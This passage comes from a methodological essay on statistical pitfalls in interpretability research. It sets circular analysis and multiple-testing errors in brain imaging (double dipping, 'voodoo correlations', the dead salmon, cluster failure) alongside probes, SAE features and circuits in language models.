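None of these experiments measured how much dependence between tokens inflates the accuracy of a probe or the significance of an SAE feature, and the percentages from brain recordings do not apply to language model activations. Researchers can measure the inflation in their own data by adapting a check that Adolf and colleagues suggest for scans. They would repeatedly assign random labels to the documents and rerun the whole analysis. If far more than 5% of the runs produce a significant result, the analysis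 is treating dependent tokens as independent evidence.

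## Choosing and measuring on the same data

Splitting the data by document protects a test set only if the researcher has not already used that test set to decide what to test. Researchers in both fields record far more units than they can describe, so they choose a few to report on. If they choose the units and measure them on the same data, the measurements will be biased towards whatever they were looking for.

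### What makes an analysis circular

An analysis is circular if a researcher uses the same data to choose what to measure and to measure it, and the choice would favour certain results even if the null hypothesis were true. Imaging researchers also call this double dipping. Using data twice is harmless when the choice does not bias the result. For example, a researcher can pick attention heads by layer and then measure their responses to French, because a head's layer does not depend on noise in its responses.

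Suppose an SAE has 32,768 features whose activations are pure noise, and a researcher records them on 100 prompts, half of them deceptive. The features' correlations with the deception label will be spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Any one feature has only about a 0.00004 chance of a correlation beyond 0.4 in either direction, but with 32,768 features, about 1.3 can be expected to have one. The best feature will therefore typically correlate with the label at about 0.4. On 100 new prompts, that feature's correlation will probably be close to zero.

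A Bonferroni correction for multiple testing would catch this false positive, because it requires a correlation of about 0.46, which the best noise feature will rarely reach. But the correction does not make the measured correlations accurate. Suppose another feature has a true correlation of 0.3 with deception. It would pass about 3% of the time, and only when chance raises its measured correlation to 0.46 or more. The researcher would then have found a real effect but overstated it by at least half. On new prompts, the measured correlation would average 0.3.

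Multiple testing mainly increases the chance that a reported effect is not real, while circularity mainly makes effects look larger than they are. Circularity can also produce false positives if the researcher runs a further test on the selected units using the same data.

### Double dipping in brain imaging

Splitting data into training and test sets does not help if the selection came before the split, as Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) showed in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to select voxels in a part of the brain that responds to objects, keeping every voxel whose activity differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered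 ones.

The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgment task with more than 90% accuracy, but the same analysis did equally well on random numbers. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so the original finding had been an artefact. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant, so that finding was real but overstated.

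The noise features would produce the same error. Suppose the researcher picks the 20 features that correlate most strongly with the label across all 100 prompts, then cross-validates a probe that adds them up, each with the sign of its correlation in the training prompts. The 20 features would correlate with the label at about 0.35 on average in both the training and held-out prompts. Their sum would classify about 95% of the held-out prompts correctly, although no feature carries any information about deception.

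Kriegeskorte and colleagues also simulated a study that corrected properly for multiple tests. They placed a region of 100 voxels in a noisy volume and made it equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, then used the same data to test whether it responded more strongly to A than to B. The test was significant at 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations, although the true difference was zero. Voxels at the edge of the region were more likely to be selected if their noise happened to be high during A.

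"Circular analysis in systems neuroscience" reviewed all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. It found at least one circular analysis in 57 papers (42%), and another 20 (14%) gave too little detail to tell. It did not conclude that these papers' main claims were wrong, since a main claim may not depend on the circular analysis, and the distortion may be small.

They proposed that researchers first consider analysing every location and correcting for multiple tests, which avoids selection. Researchers who need to select locations should show that the result is independent of the selection under the null hypothesis, or measure it on independent data. If they use cross-validation, they must repeat the selection in every fold.

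Showing independence is harder than it seems. Selecting voxels by their total response to A and B appears to be fair to a later test of the difference between A and B. If $\hat{A}$ and $\hat{B}$ are the average responses, from $n_A$ and $n_B$ independent readings with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance between the two measures is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{A}+\hat{B},\ \hat{A}-\hat{B}) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{A})-\mathrm{Var}(\hat{B}) = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{n_A}-\frac{1}{n_B}\Big)$$

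This is zero only if the conditions have equally many readings. If B has fewer readings, its average is noisier, so the selection favours voxels where noise has raised that average. The same would happen if a researcher picked the most active SAE features overall and then compared their activations on 900 harmless and 100 harmful prompts.

### The "voodoo correlations" dispute

Another 2009 paper criticised particular studies by name and caused a much larger argument. It first circulated as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience" before Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) published it as *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*. They had noticed correlations between brain activity and personality that seemed too high to be possible. In one study of 13 people, distress at social rejection correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior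 cingulate cortex. In another study, proneness to anxiety correlated at 0.96 with a region's response to angry speech.

Their argument relied on reliability, which is how well repeated measurements of the same people agree. Noise in either measure weakens the observed correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

Vul and colleagues estimated that personality scales rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and fMRI measures rarely above 0.7. Even a perfect relationship should then produce an observed correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 0.75$ on average. A small study can exceed this by luck, but many studies had reported higher correlations.

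They found 55 articles that reported such correlations and asked the researchers how they had calculated them. Of the 53 teams that answered, 28 had correlated activity in every voxel with the personality measure, selected the voxels with high correlations, and then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. Most of the highest correlations came from these studies.

Vul and colleagues then applied the procedure to simulated noise, with 10 people and 10,000 voxels. About 100 voxels pass a threshold of p < 0.01 by chance. In a sample of 10, a voxel has to correlate with the trait at more than 0.7 to pass, so each of these voxels appears to be strongly related to it. Averaging them cancels much of the noise that is unrelated to the trait and raises the correlation further. The resulting scatterplot looks convincing, with no outliers.

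Selection can also create a false difference between groups. In a study of jealousy, researchers chose a spot in the insula because its activity correlated with jealousy in men. The correlation there was 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, which looked like a large sex difference, but the selection had inflated only the men's correlation. A second region, chosen for its correlation in women, had the opposite pattern.

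Vul and colleagues concluded that a large and prominent part of the field was "producing a profusion of numbers that should not be believed". They urged the researchers to reanalyse their data and publish corrections. The researchers could, for example, select voxels using half of the runs and measure the correlation in the other half.

### The replies and the joint paper

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They said that the researchers had run one test across the whole brain, not two, and had then described the regions that passed it. Lieberman and colleagues also presented a simulation in which noise alone rarely produced large correlations at typical sample sizes. They disputed the assumptions behind the reliability ceiling and calculated from the survey's data that selection had raised the correlations by only about 0.12.

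That is still substantial, since raising a correlation from 0.60 to 0.72 increases the share of variance it explains from 36% to 52%. The estimate may also be too low, because the correlations in the studies without circular analysis may be inflated too. As Vul and colleagues had pointed out, journals prefer significant results, and correlations much below 0.5 would often not have been significant in samples of this size.

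Critics quoted by The Psychologist found that the survey had left out about 50 correlations from the papers it reviewed, almost all of which would have weakened its case. Vul and colleagues attributed the omissions to clerical errors and corrected them in the published version.

Statisticians mostly took positions between the two sides. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, thought Vul and colleagues' argument was overstated and wrongly cast suspicion on sound testing methods. Lazar, in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009), called the problem a form of selection bias that was neither new nor unique to fMRI. Lindquist and Gelman, in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, agreed with Lieberman and colleagues that researchers rarely ran a second test on the selected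 voxels. But they agreed with Vul and colleagues that the reported correlations would be "radically inflated", even with a proper correction for multiple tests.

As an alternative, Lindquist and Gelman suggested a multilevel model, which estimates all the voxels together and pulls each estimate towards the average, with noisier estimates pulled more strongly. A researcher could then use all the data both to choose voxels and to measure their effects, because the model shrinks the extreme values that selection would pick out. The model requires assumptions about how the true effects are distributed and how the voxels depend on one another, which Lindquist and Gelman admitted would be difficult to get right.

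Much of the dispute arose because Lieberman and colleagues wanted to know where in the brain a correlation existed, while Vul and colleagues cared about how strong it was. According to Discover's *The Voodoo Strikes Back*, Vul and colleagues later distinguished circularity from a misapplied correction for multiple tests, which was far more damaging but which they had found in only two papers.

In 2010, Kriegeskorte, Lindquist, Nichols, Poldrack and Vul each answered 14 questions in a joint paper, *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. Lieberman's team did not take part. The five agreed that slight distortions were common and severe errors were less common, that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, and that a test on circularly selected data is never acceptable. They disagreed about whether to publish circular estimates. Nichols accepted them if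 they were clearly marked, while Vul thought they could only mislead.

### The best of many layers

Language model researchers face the same problem when they train a probe on every layer and report the best result. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives how far the best-measured of $K$ candidates overstates its true performance on average. If the candidates have not previously been tuned to the evaluation set, the overstatement is

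$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose a probe is 80% accurate in every layer, so $h^2 = 0$. With 1,000 test prompts, each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The best of 32 layers would appear about 2.6 points too accurate, and the best of 1,024 attention heads about 4.1 points. With 100 prompts, these overestimates would be about 8 and 13 points.

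The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, and researchers test them on the same prompts, so their errors should be similar, which reduces the inflation. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the best of 12 layers with a layer chosen on other data and found little inflation. Accuracy differed by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

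In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the score at the chosen layer differed between validation and test data by an average of 4.3% across 12 models. The score was lower on the test data in nine of the models, which is the direction expected when the layer is chosen on the validation data. However, if higher and lower scores were equally likely, at least nine of 12 models would score lower about 7% of the time. The largest drop was from 0.275 to 0.236.

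Two other results are less informative about this inflation than they seem. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found no clear inflation, but it compared a setting chosen on inner folds with one fixed in advance, so neither setting was chosen for its score on the test data. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes to detect false statements and chose five layers using only training data. The average of the five probes had an AUROC of 0.954, against 0.952 for the single best layer picked afterwards. Averaging probes itself improves accuracy, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of selection. Their results do suggest that always using the middle layer, which gave an AUROC of 0.941, is a simple way to avoid selection.

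The inflation can be much larger in noisier data. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested networks trained on electrical recordings from the scalp. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the output layer when the researchers chose it on test data, but did worse than the output layer when they chose it on validation data.

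Selection also raises the score expected by chance. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish language models, shuffled the labels 1,000 times and searched for the best layer again each time. The best layer's AUROC on shuffled labels averaged about 0.65, whereas chance for a single layer is 0.5. The 95th percentile was between 0.721 and 0.742 in the four models, so a probe that scored 0.70 would not have been significant. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) used the same kind of test to account for a search over 29 layers. A permutation test that shuffles the labels but keeps the original best layer would miss the inflation caused by the search.

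Even an unbiased score does not show that the chosen layer is better than the others. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer within each training set and scores it on held-out data. Over 50 random splits, the procedure chose layer 30 most often, but only 16 times, followed by layer 29 with 13. The neighbouring layers were statistically indistinguishable.

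Circular selection also matters less when it biases results against the researcher's claim. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that probes for ambiguous questions often transfer poorly to new subject areas. The researchers picked the best layer separately for each new area. This choice could only make transfer look better, so it cannot explain the poor results.

### Steering strengths, SAE probes and localisers

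Researchers can steer a model by adding a vector to its activations, for instance to make it less inclined to flatter the user. They have to choose a layer and a strength, and often try dozens of combinations. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tuned the strength on one half of the questions, because tuning on the test questions would have inflated the results. But 12 to 15% of the test questions had also been used for tuning.

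*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) also separates validation from test data and reduces the number of candidate layers. It ranks layers by how well the training activations separate the two kinds of behaviour, then tries only the top three. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, these were at or near the best layer for most behaviours. By the formula above, the highest score among three equally good candidates is inflated by less than half as much as the highest among 32. Both teams avoided most of the inflation, so their results do not show how large it would have been.

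Choosing between methods can also be circular. If a researcher tries SAE probes and ordinary probes on many datasets, SAE probes will score higher on some of them by chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by choosing the method for each dataset on validation data and scoring the choice on test data. SAE probes did score higher on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve the test scores, so these occasional advantages were of little use to someone choosing a method in advance.

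Imaging researchers use a standard method, the functional localiser, to separate selection from measurement. They run a short task to find a region in each person, such as one that responds more to faces than to houses, and then study that region with different data. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They identified language-selective units in 18 models by comparing activations on sentences with activations on strings of made-up words. Ablating these units severely impaired performance on language tasks, but ablating random units did not.

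This design avoids circularity because the damage is measured separately, on different tasks. Using the units' preference for sentences on the localiser prompts as evidence that they are selective would have been circular. If a researcher ranked units that were pure noise by their test statistic and kept the top 1%, those units would have an average statistic of about 2.7 on the localiser prompts and about zero on new ones.

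### Circuits on new prompts

Researchers used to score circuits on the same prompts they had found them with. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes this as the convention but uses separate prompts for testing. For the task about Mary and John, it uses 200 prompts to find a circuit, 200 for validation and 36,084 for testing. Separate test prompts have since become common. For example, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits on 1,000 prompts and used 200 others to measure the effect of ablating them.

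The gap between training and test accuracy can be large when a method has many connections to choose from. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), a circuit that linked sparse features to the model's prediction was 99.36% accurate on the training prompts and 71.10% on the test prompts. A small penalty on the number of connections raised test accuracy only to 72.77%.

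A good score on held-out prompts may still apply only to one kind of prompt. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 new prompts from the same variant and 200 from another. Their measure was faithfulness:

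$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the correct answer, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the whole circuit ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

The table shows how many pairs of variants had circuits that worked on each other's prompts, across three models. Rai and colleagues counted a failure only if the drop was larger than the noise in the test scores.

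| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the object in the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on new prompts about that box, but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. A researcher who tested it only on prompts about the first box would have missed this drop.

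A circuit can also have high faithfulness on held-out prompts from its own dataset while combining two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. Yet a single circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task.

Averages also hide failures on individual prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which published circuits and the full model disagree most. One circuit was supposed to explain how a model fills in the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. When the next argument was "tag", the full model predicted it correctly, but the circuit's top prediction was "result". Because this search selects the worst cases, it can show that a circuit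 is incomplete but not how often it fails.

Researchers may also choose the most faithful of several circuits and assume that it will best reproduce the behaviour. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested this assumption using separate prompts for discovery and evaluation. Of two circuits of equal size, the more faithful one sometimes reproduced the behaviour less well. Among such pairs in one setting, the more faithful circuit performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse than the other on held-out prompts.

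### Labels based on the strongest activations

When researchers name a feature after reading the texts that activate it most, the label describes a selected sample. Bolukbasi and colleagues found this problem in BERT, an early Google language model (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). In one dataset, the sentences that most activated a neuron in the final layer suggested that it responded to song titles. In another, made up of 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, the top sentences were unrelated to song titles. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the neurons in the BERT study averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

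Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. If a neuron responds to a direction that no human concept quite matches, the sentences that activate it most strongly may all be about music in a set of encyclopedia articles and about something else in a set of novels. They advised researchers to use several datasets.

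Testing the label on more of the strongest activations from the same dataset does not solve the problem, even if the researcher has not read those texts. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens, and the 100 strongest activations are all on song titles. A label based on 50 of them would fit the other 50 perfectly, but it might be wrong for the other 9,900 tokens. A fairer test would sample activations of every strength. It would also include song titles chosen without looking at the feature, to check whether the feature is active on them.

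Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its label and only on those. Even the labels with the highest confidence scores had high error rates.

### What counts as a new prompt

Imaging researchers who want independent data have to pay for more scanning or set aside part of the data they have. Language model researchers can usually write or generate another thousand prompts and run them in minutes, so they have little reason to select and measure on the same prompts. New data is harder to get when people have to label the prompts or when the behaviour is rare.

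Whether new prompts are independent depends on the claim. The 2010 joint paper made the same point about brains. Separate runs from the same scan can show that a region found in one person responds to faces in that person. Showing that a location responds to faces in people generally requires different people, because each person's peculiarities appear in all of their runs. Similarly, new prompts from one template can support a claim about that template. A claim about deception in general requires prompts that differ in wording, subject and source, and a claim about language models in general requires other models.

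Prompts can also be related in less obvious ways. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses pairs of true and false statements on the same topic, so it keeps each pair together when dividing the data. A test set also loses its independence if a researcher keeps revising a method until the test score improves, because the researcher is then using the test set to choose among versions of the method.

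Validation data from the same source as the training data can lead to a poor choice even without circularity. Von Klinski and colleagues used the usual validation procedure to choose a layer for one of their Llama 3.3 70B lie detectors, a probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest. At the chosen layer, layer 4, the probe scored only 0.645 at telling the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones. It scored 0.862 at layer 22, which they chose using role-play data instead.

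## Testing thousands of locations or features at once

Even without circular selection, a researcher who tests many units will get false positives. Suppose they test all 32,768 features of an SAE for a link with deception, using a significance threshold of 0.05. If no feature has such a link, about 1,638 features (0.05 × 32,768) will pass anyway.

### Familywise error and false discovery rates

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For $m$ independent tests at a threshold of $\alpha$, with no real effects, it is

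$$1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

At a threshold of 0.05, this is 40% for ten tests and 99.4% for 100.

The Bonferroni correction instead uses a threshold of $\alpha/m$ for each unit. The probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the familywise error rate is at most $m \times \alpha/m = \alpha$. This holds even if the tests depend on one another. For 32,768 features, the threshold is 0.05/32,768, or about 0.0000015.

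Many real but weak effects will miss such a strict threshold. A researcher who wants a list of promising features may prefer to accept some false positives, provided they make up only a small part of the list. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive:

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

Here $R$ is the number of positive results and $V$ is the number of false positives. Suppose 1,000 of the 32,768 features are linked to deception, and an uncorrected test at 0.05 detects 80% of them. The researcher gets 800 true positives and about 1,588 false positives, so about two-thirds of the listed features are not linked to deception.

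The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, from 1995, keeps the false discovery rate below a chosen level $q$. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is no higher than $kq/m$, and declares the first $k$ results positive. The table applies both corrections to ten p-values, with $q$ and $\alpha$ at 0.05.

| Rank $k$ | p-value | $kq/m$ | Bonferroni (0.005) | Benjamini-Hochberg |
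|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Positive | Positive |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Positive | Positive |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | | Positive |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | | Positive |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | | Positive |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | | |
| 7 to 10 | 0.21 or more | 0.035 to 0.050 | | |

Without correction, six results would pass. The third p-value is above its own threshold, but it counts as positive because the fifth is below its threshold.

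The procedure works because a threshold of $t$ produces at most about $mt$ false positives. If $k$ results pass, roughly $mt/k$ of them are false, and the procedure picks the largest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below $q$. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that it also holds for any other dependence if the thresholds are divided by $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$, which is about 11 for 32,768 features.

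### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon with fMRI while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person must have been feeling. They used the standard regression to compare the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a cluster of at least three such voxels.

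Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels passed the significance threshold, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. When Bennett and colleagues controlled either the familywise error rate or the false discovery rate, none did, even at a lenient level of 0.25.

Chance alone should give about eight of 8,064 voxels a p-value below 0.001. The researchers found sixteen, which is not surprising because they had smoothed the images, as is usual. Smoothing makes neighbouring voxels alike, so false positives come in clumps. The researchers also did not correct for autocorrelation, which may have added a few more.

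In the journal paper of the same title, Bennett and colleagues found that 143 of 490 fMRI studies (29%) in five journals in 2008 had not corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, 33 of 42 presenters had not corrected for them, although all the major analysis programs offered corrections. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) cites an earlier review in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction.

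Many of these researchers relied on a rule of thumb instead, such as a threshold of 0.001 and a minimum cluster of ten voxels. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested that rule on random groups of healthy people who had done no task. With all but one of the software tools they tried, the rule produced at least one false cluster in 50 to 90% of the analyses.

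The experiment gave Méloux and colleagues the title of their paper on interpretability, which describes a counterpart with a randomised BERT model.

### Testing clusters instead of voxels

A Bonferroni correction is too strict for brain scans because neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so their tests are not independent. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* puts the number of voxels in a typical study at roughly 50,000. If these voxels came in groups of 27 with identical signals, dividing the threshold by 50,000 would reduce the familywise error rate to about 0.2% instead of the intended 5%, and the study would miss many real effects.

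Most imaging researchers therefore test clusters. They keep every voxel that passes an uncorrected threshold, usually 0.01 or 0.001, and then check whether any group of adjacent voxels is larger than chance would produce. The initial threshold is called the cluster-defining threshold.

The standard programs calculate the size of chance clusters from random field theory, which treats the noise as a smooth random surface. If chance clusters contain $\bar{n}$ voxels on average, the probability that one has at least $k$ voxels is approximately

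$$P(n \geq k) \approx \exp\left[-\left(\frac{1.33\,k}{\bar{n}}\right)^{2/3}\right]$$

If chance produces $\bar{c}$ clusters on average, the familywise error rate is about $1-\exp[-\bar{c}\,P(n \geq k)]$, where $P(n \geq k)$ is the probability that a chance cluster has at least $k$ voxels. If there are 20 chance clusters on average, with an average size of 50 voxels, a cluster needs about 550 voxels to be significant at 0.05. If the program underestimates how much the noise clumps, and chance clusters really average 75 voxels, the same cut-off gives a familywise error rate of 19%.

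### Three million analyses of people at rest

In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) checked these calculations against real scans. Like Adolf and colleagues, they analysed resting-state scans as if the participants had been doing a task, so every significant result was a false positive. They drew random groups from 499 healthy people scanned in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu, and tested either for activation in one group or for a difference between two.

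They ran 1,000 random analyses for each combination of settings, three million in total, with SPM, FSL and AFNI, the three most common programs. The familywise error rate is the share of analyses with at least one significant result. The typical ranges for clusters in the table come from *fMRI clustering and false-positive rates* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a critical letter by the team that maintains AFNI.

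| Method | Familywise error rate (intended: 5%) |
|---|---|
| Single voxels, standard programs | Often below 5% |
| Clusters, threshold of 0.001 | Mostly 5 to 15% |
| Clusters, threshold of 0.01 | Mostly 20 to 40%, at most 70% |
| Permutation test, two groups | About 5% |
| Permutation test, one group | About 5% in many settings, at most 40% |

Eklund and colleagues traced the errors to two wrong assumptions about how smooth the noise is. The correlation between voxels falls with distance along a curve with a much longer tail than the bell-shaped curve the programs assumed. Distant voxels are therefore more alike, and chance clusters larger, than predicted. The noise is also smoother in some parts of the brain than in others, while the programs assumed it was equally smooth throughout. A stricter cluster-defining threshold leaves smaller clusters, for which the long tail matters less.

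The permutation test makes neither assumption. To compare two groups, it shuffles people between them many times and records the largest cluster anywhere in the brain each time. A cluster in the real data is significant if it is larger than the largest cluster in 95% of the shuffles. This controls the familywise error rate, because a false positive anywhere means the largest cluster has exceeded the cut-off. The study of Polish language models used the same idea, repeating its search for the best layer after every shuffle.

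With one group, the test randomly flips the sign of each person's activation map, because there are no labels to shuffle. This is valid only if errors are equally likely in both directions.

### The critics and the authors' answers

Much of the press coverage blamed a 15-year-old bug in AFNI, but fixing it lowered the familywise error rate only from 31.0% to 27.1% in one example with a threshold of 0.01. Cox and colleagues also objected to the emphasis on the 70% error rate, which came from one combination: the Oulu scans, one group of 40 people, light smoothing, FSL and a threshold of 0.01. Eklund and colleagues agreed that quoting the maximum had given too pessimistic a picture.

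Many readers also misunderstood the 70% figure. The blogger Neuroskeptic pointed out in *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* that a 70% chance of at least one false positive does not mean that 70% of positive results are false. For example, a study might report ten real clusters and one false one.

*Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (Flandin and Friston, 2017) argued that the method, which Friston had helped develop, fails only with a low cluster-defining threshold, already a known limit of the approximation. This objection is largely right about the size of the problem, but even at a threshold of 0.001 the error rates were almost always above 5%. A commentary on *Cluster failure* (Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues, 2017) added that the results depend heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the scans. Eklund and colleagues had left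 this resolution at the default of 2 mm.

Other critics doubted that resting scans were a fair test, because people at rest have real brain activity, particularly in the default network, and might by chance share a pattern that fits the imaginary task. This could explain some false positives in single groups, but it doesn't explain differences between two random groups well, since a shared pattern should cancel out.

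Critics had also called the imaginary tasks unrealistic. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, therefore tested two new designs, each with two imaginary tasks and longer rests. In one, the order and timing of events differed for every person. Error rates did not fall in either design, and if anything, random timing raised them slightly.

They also found why the permutation test had failed for single groups. In the Oulu scans, the signal near a large vein at the top of the brain often happened to match the imaginary task at the same place in many people. They removed these artefacts with ICA FIX, a trainable program similar to ICA-AROMA. With this cleaning and a two-sided test, the error rate fell to about 5% for Beijing and Cambridge. For Oulu, they first had to retrain the program on scans from that site. The same cleaning did not repair the standard cluster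 test in FSL.

A smaller p-value from the standard test also protects less against false positives than it should. Lowering the familywise threshold from 5% to 1% should reduce false positives to a fifth of their original number, but in 18,000 analyses it reduced them only to 69%. In *Reply to Chen et al* (2018), Eklund and colleagues attribute the standard methods' higher error rates in two-sided tests to the same problem, since those tests apply a threshold of 2.5% in each direction.

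### How many papers were affected

The 2016 paper originally said its results called into question "some 40,000 fMRI studies", which was roughly the number of fMRI papers in existence. Nichols wrote in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, that he regretted the figure. The journal at first refused to publish a correction because it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed. The corrected sentence refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and mainly concerns weakly significant results.

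Nichols also made a rough estimate of how many papers had used clusters with a threshold of 0.01 or higher:

$$40{,}000 \times 0.80 \times 0.59 \times 0.79 \times 0.24 \approx 3{,}600$$

The factors are the shares of papers that contain original data, correct for multiple tests, use clusters and use the lenient threshold. By the same estimate, about 13,000 papers made no correction, which is arguably a bigger concern because some correction is usually better than none.

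*Cluster Failure Revisited* started from a narrower search that found 23,000 papers, and arrived at 2,573. That calculation omits the first factor, 0.80, and including it gives about 2,060. Both are close to a tenth of the papers found.

Nobody knows how many of these papers' findings are false, because few researchers archived the data needed to repeat the analysis. To provide some guidance, Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada reanalysed real task data in *Reevaluating “cluster failure” in fMRI using nonparametric control of the false discovery rate* (2017), using a permutation test that held the false discovery rate at 5%. Nearly all the clusters that had been significant with a threshold of 0.001 remained significant. With a threshold of 0.01, only those with a corrected p-value below 0.00001 consistently did. Eklund and colleagues replied that this cut-off probably depends on the software,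 the scanner settings, the smoothing and the number of participants.

### Knockoffs for SAE features

Language model researchers have begun to borrow methods for controlling false discoveries. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for features related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small open model, using an SAE with 32,768 features. The method uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that carry no extra information about the label. It has five steps.

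1. Record the features on 4,096 sentences from film reviews and keep the 512 with the highest average activation. This selection ignores the sentiment labels, so it is not circular.
2. Generate a knockoff for each feature. It should correlate with the other features just as the original does, but the researcher creates it without using the labels.
3. Fit one logistic regression that predicts sentiment from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that shrinks the weights towards zero.
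4. Score each feature by how much larger its weight is than its knockoff's, $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$.
5. Select the features that score at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\max(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \geq t\})} \leq q$$

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction should be interchangeable with its knockoff, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features that score below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless features score above $t$. Unlike the basic Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee, the knockoff guarantee holds however the features depend on one another.

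With $q$ at 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have scored below −0.158, because the formula gives $(1+11)/129 \approx 0.093$ for 11 features and $(1+12)/129 \approx 0.101$, which is above 10%, for 12.

### Whether the other 75% are noise

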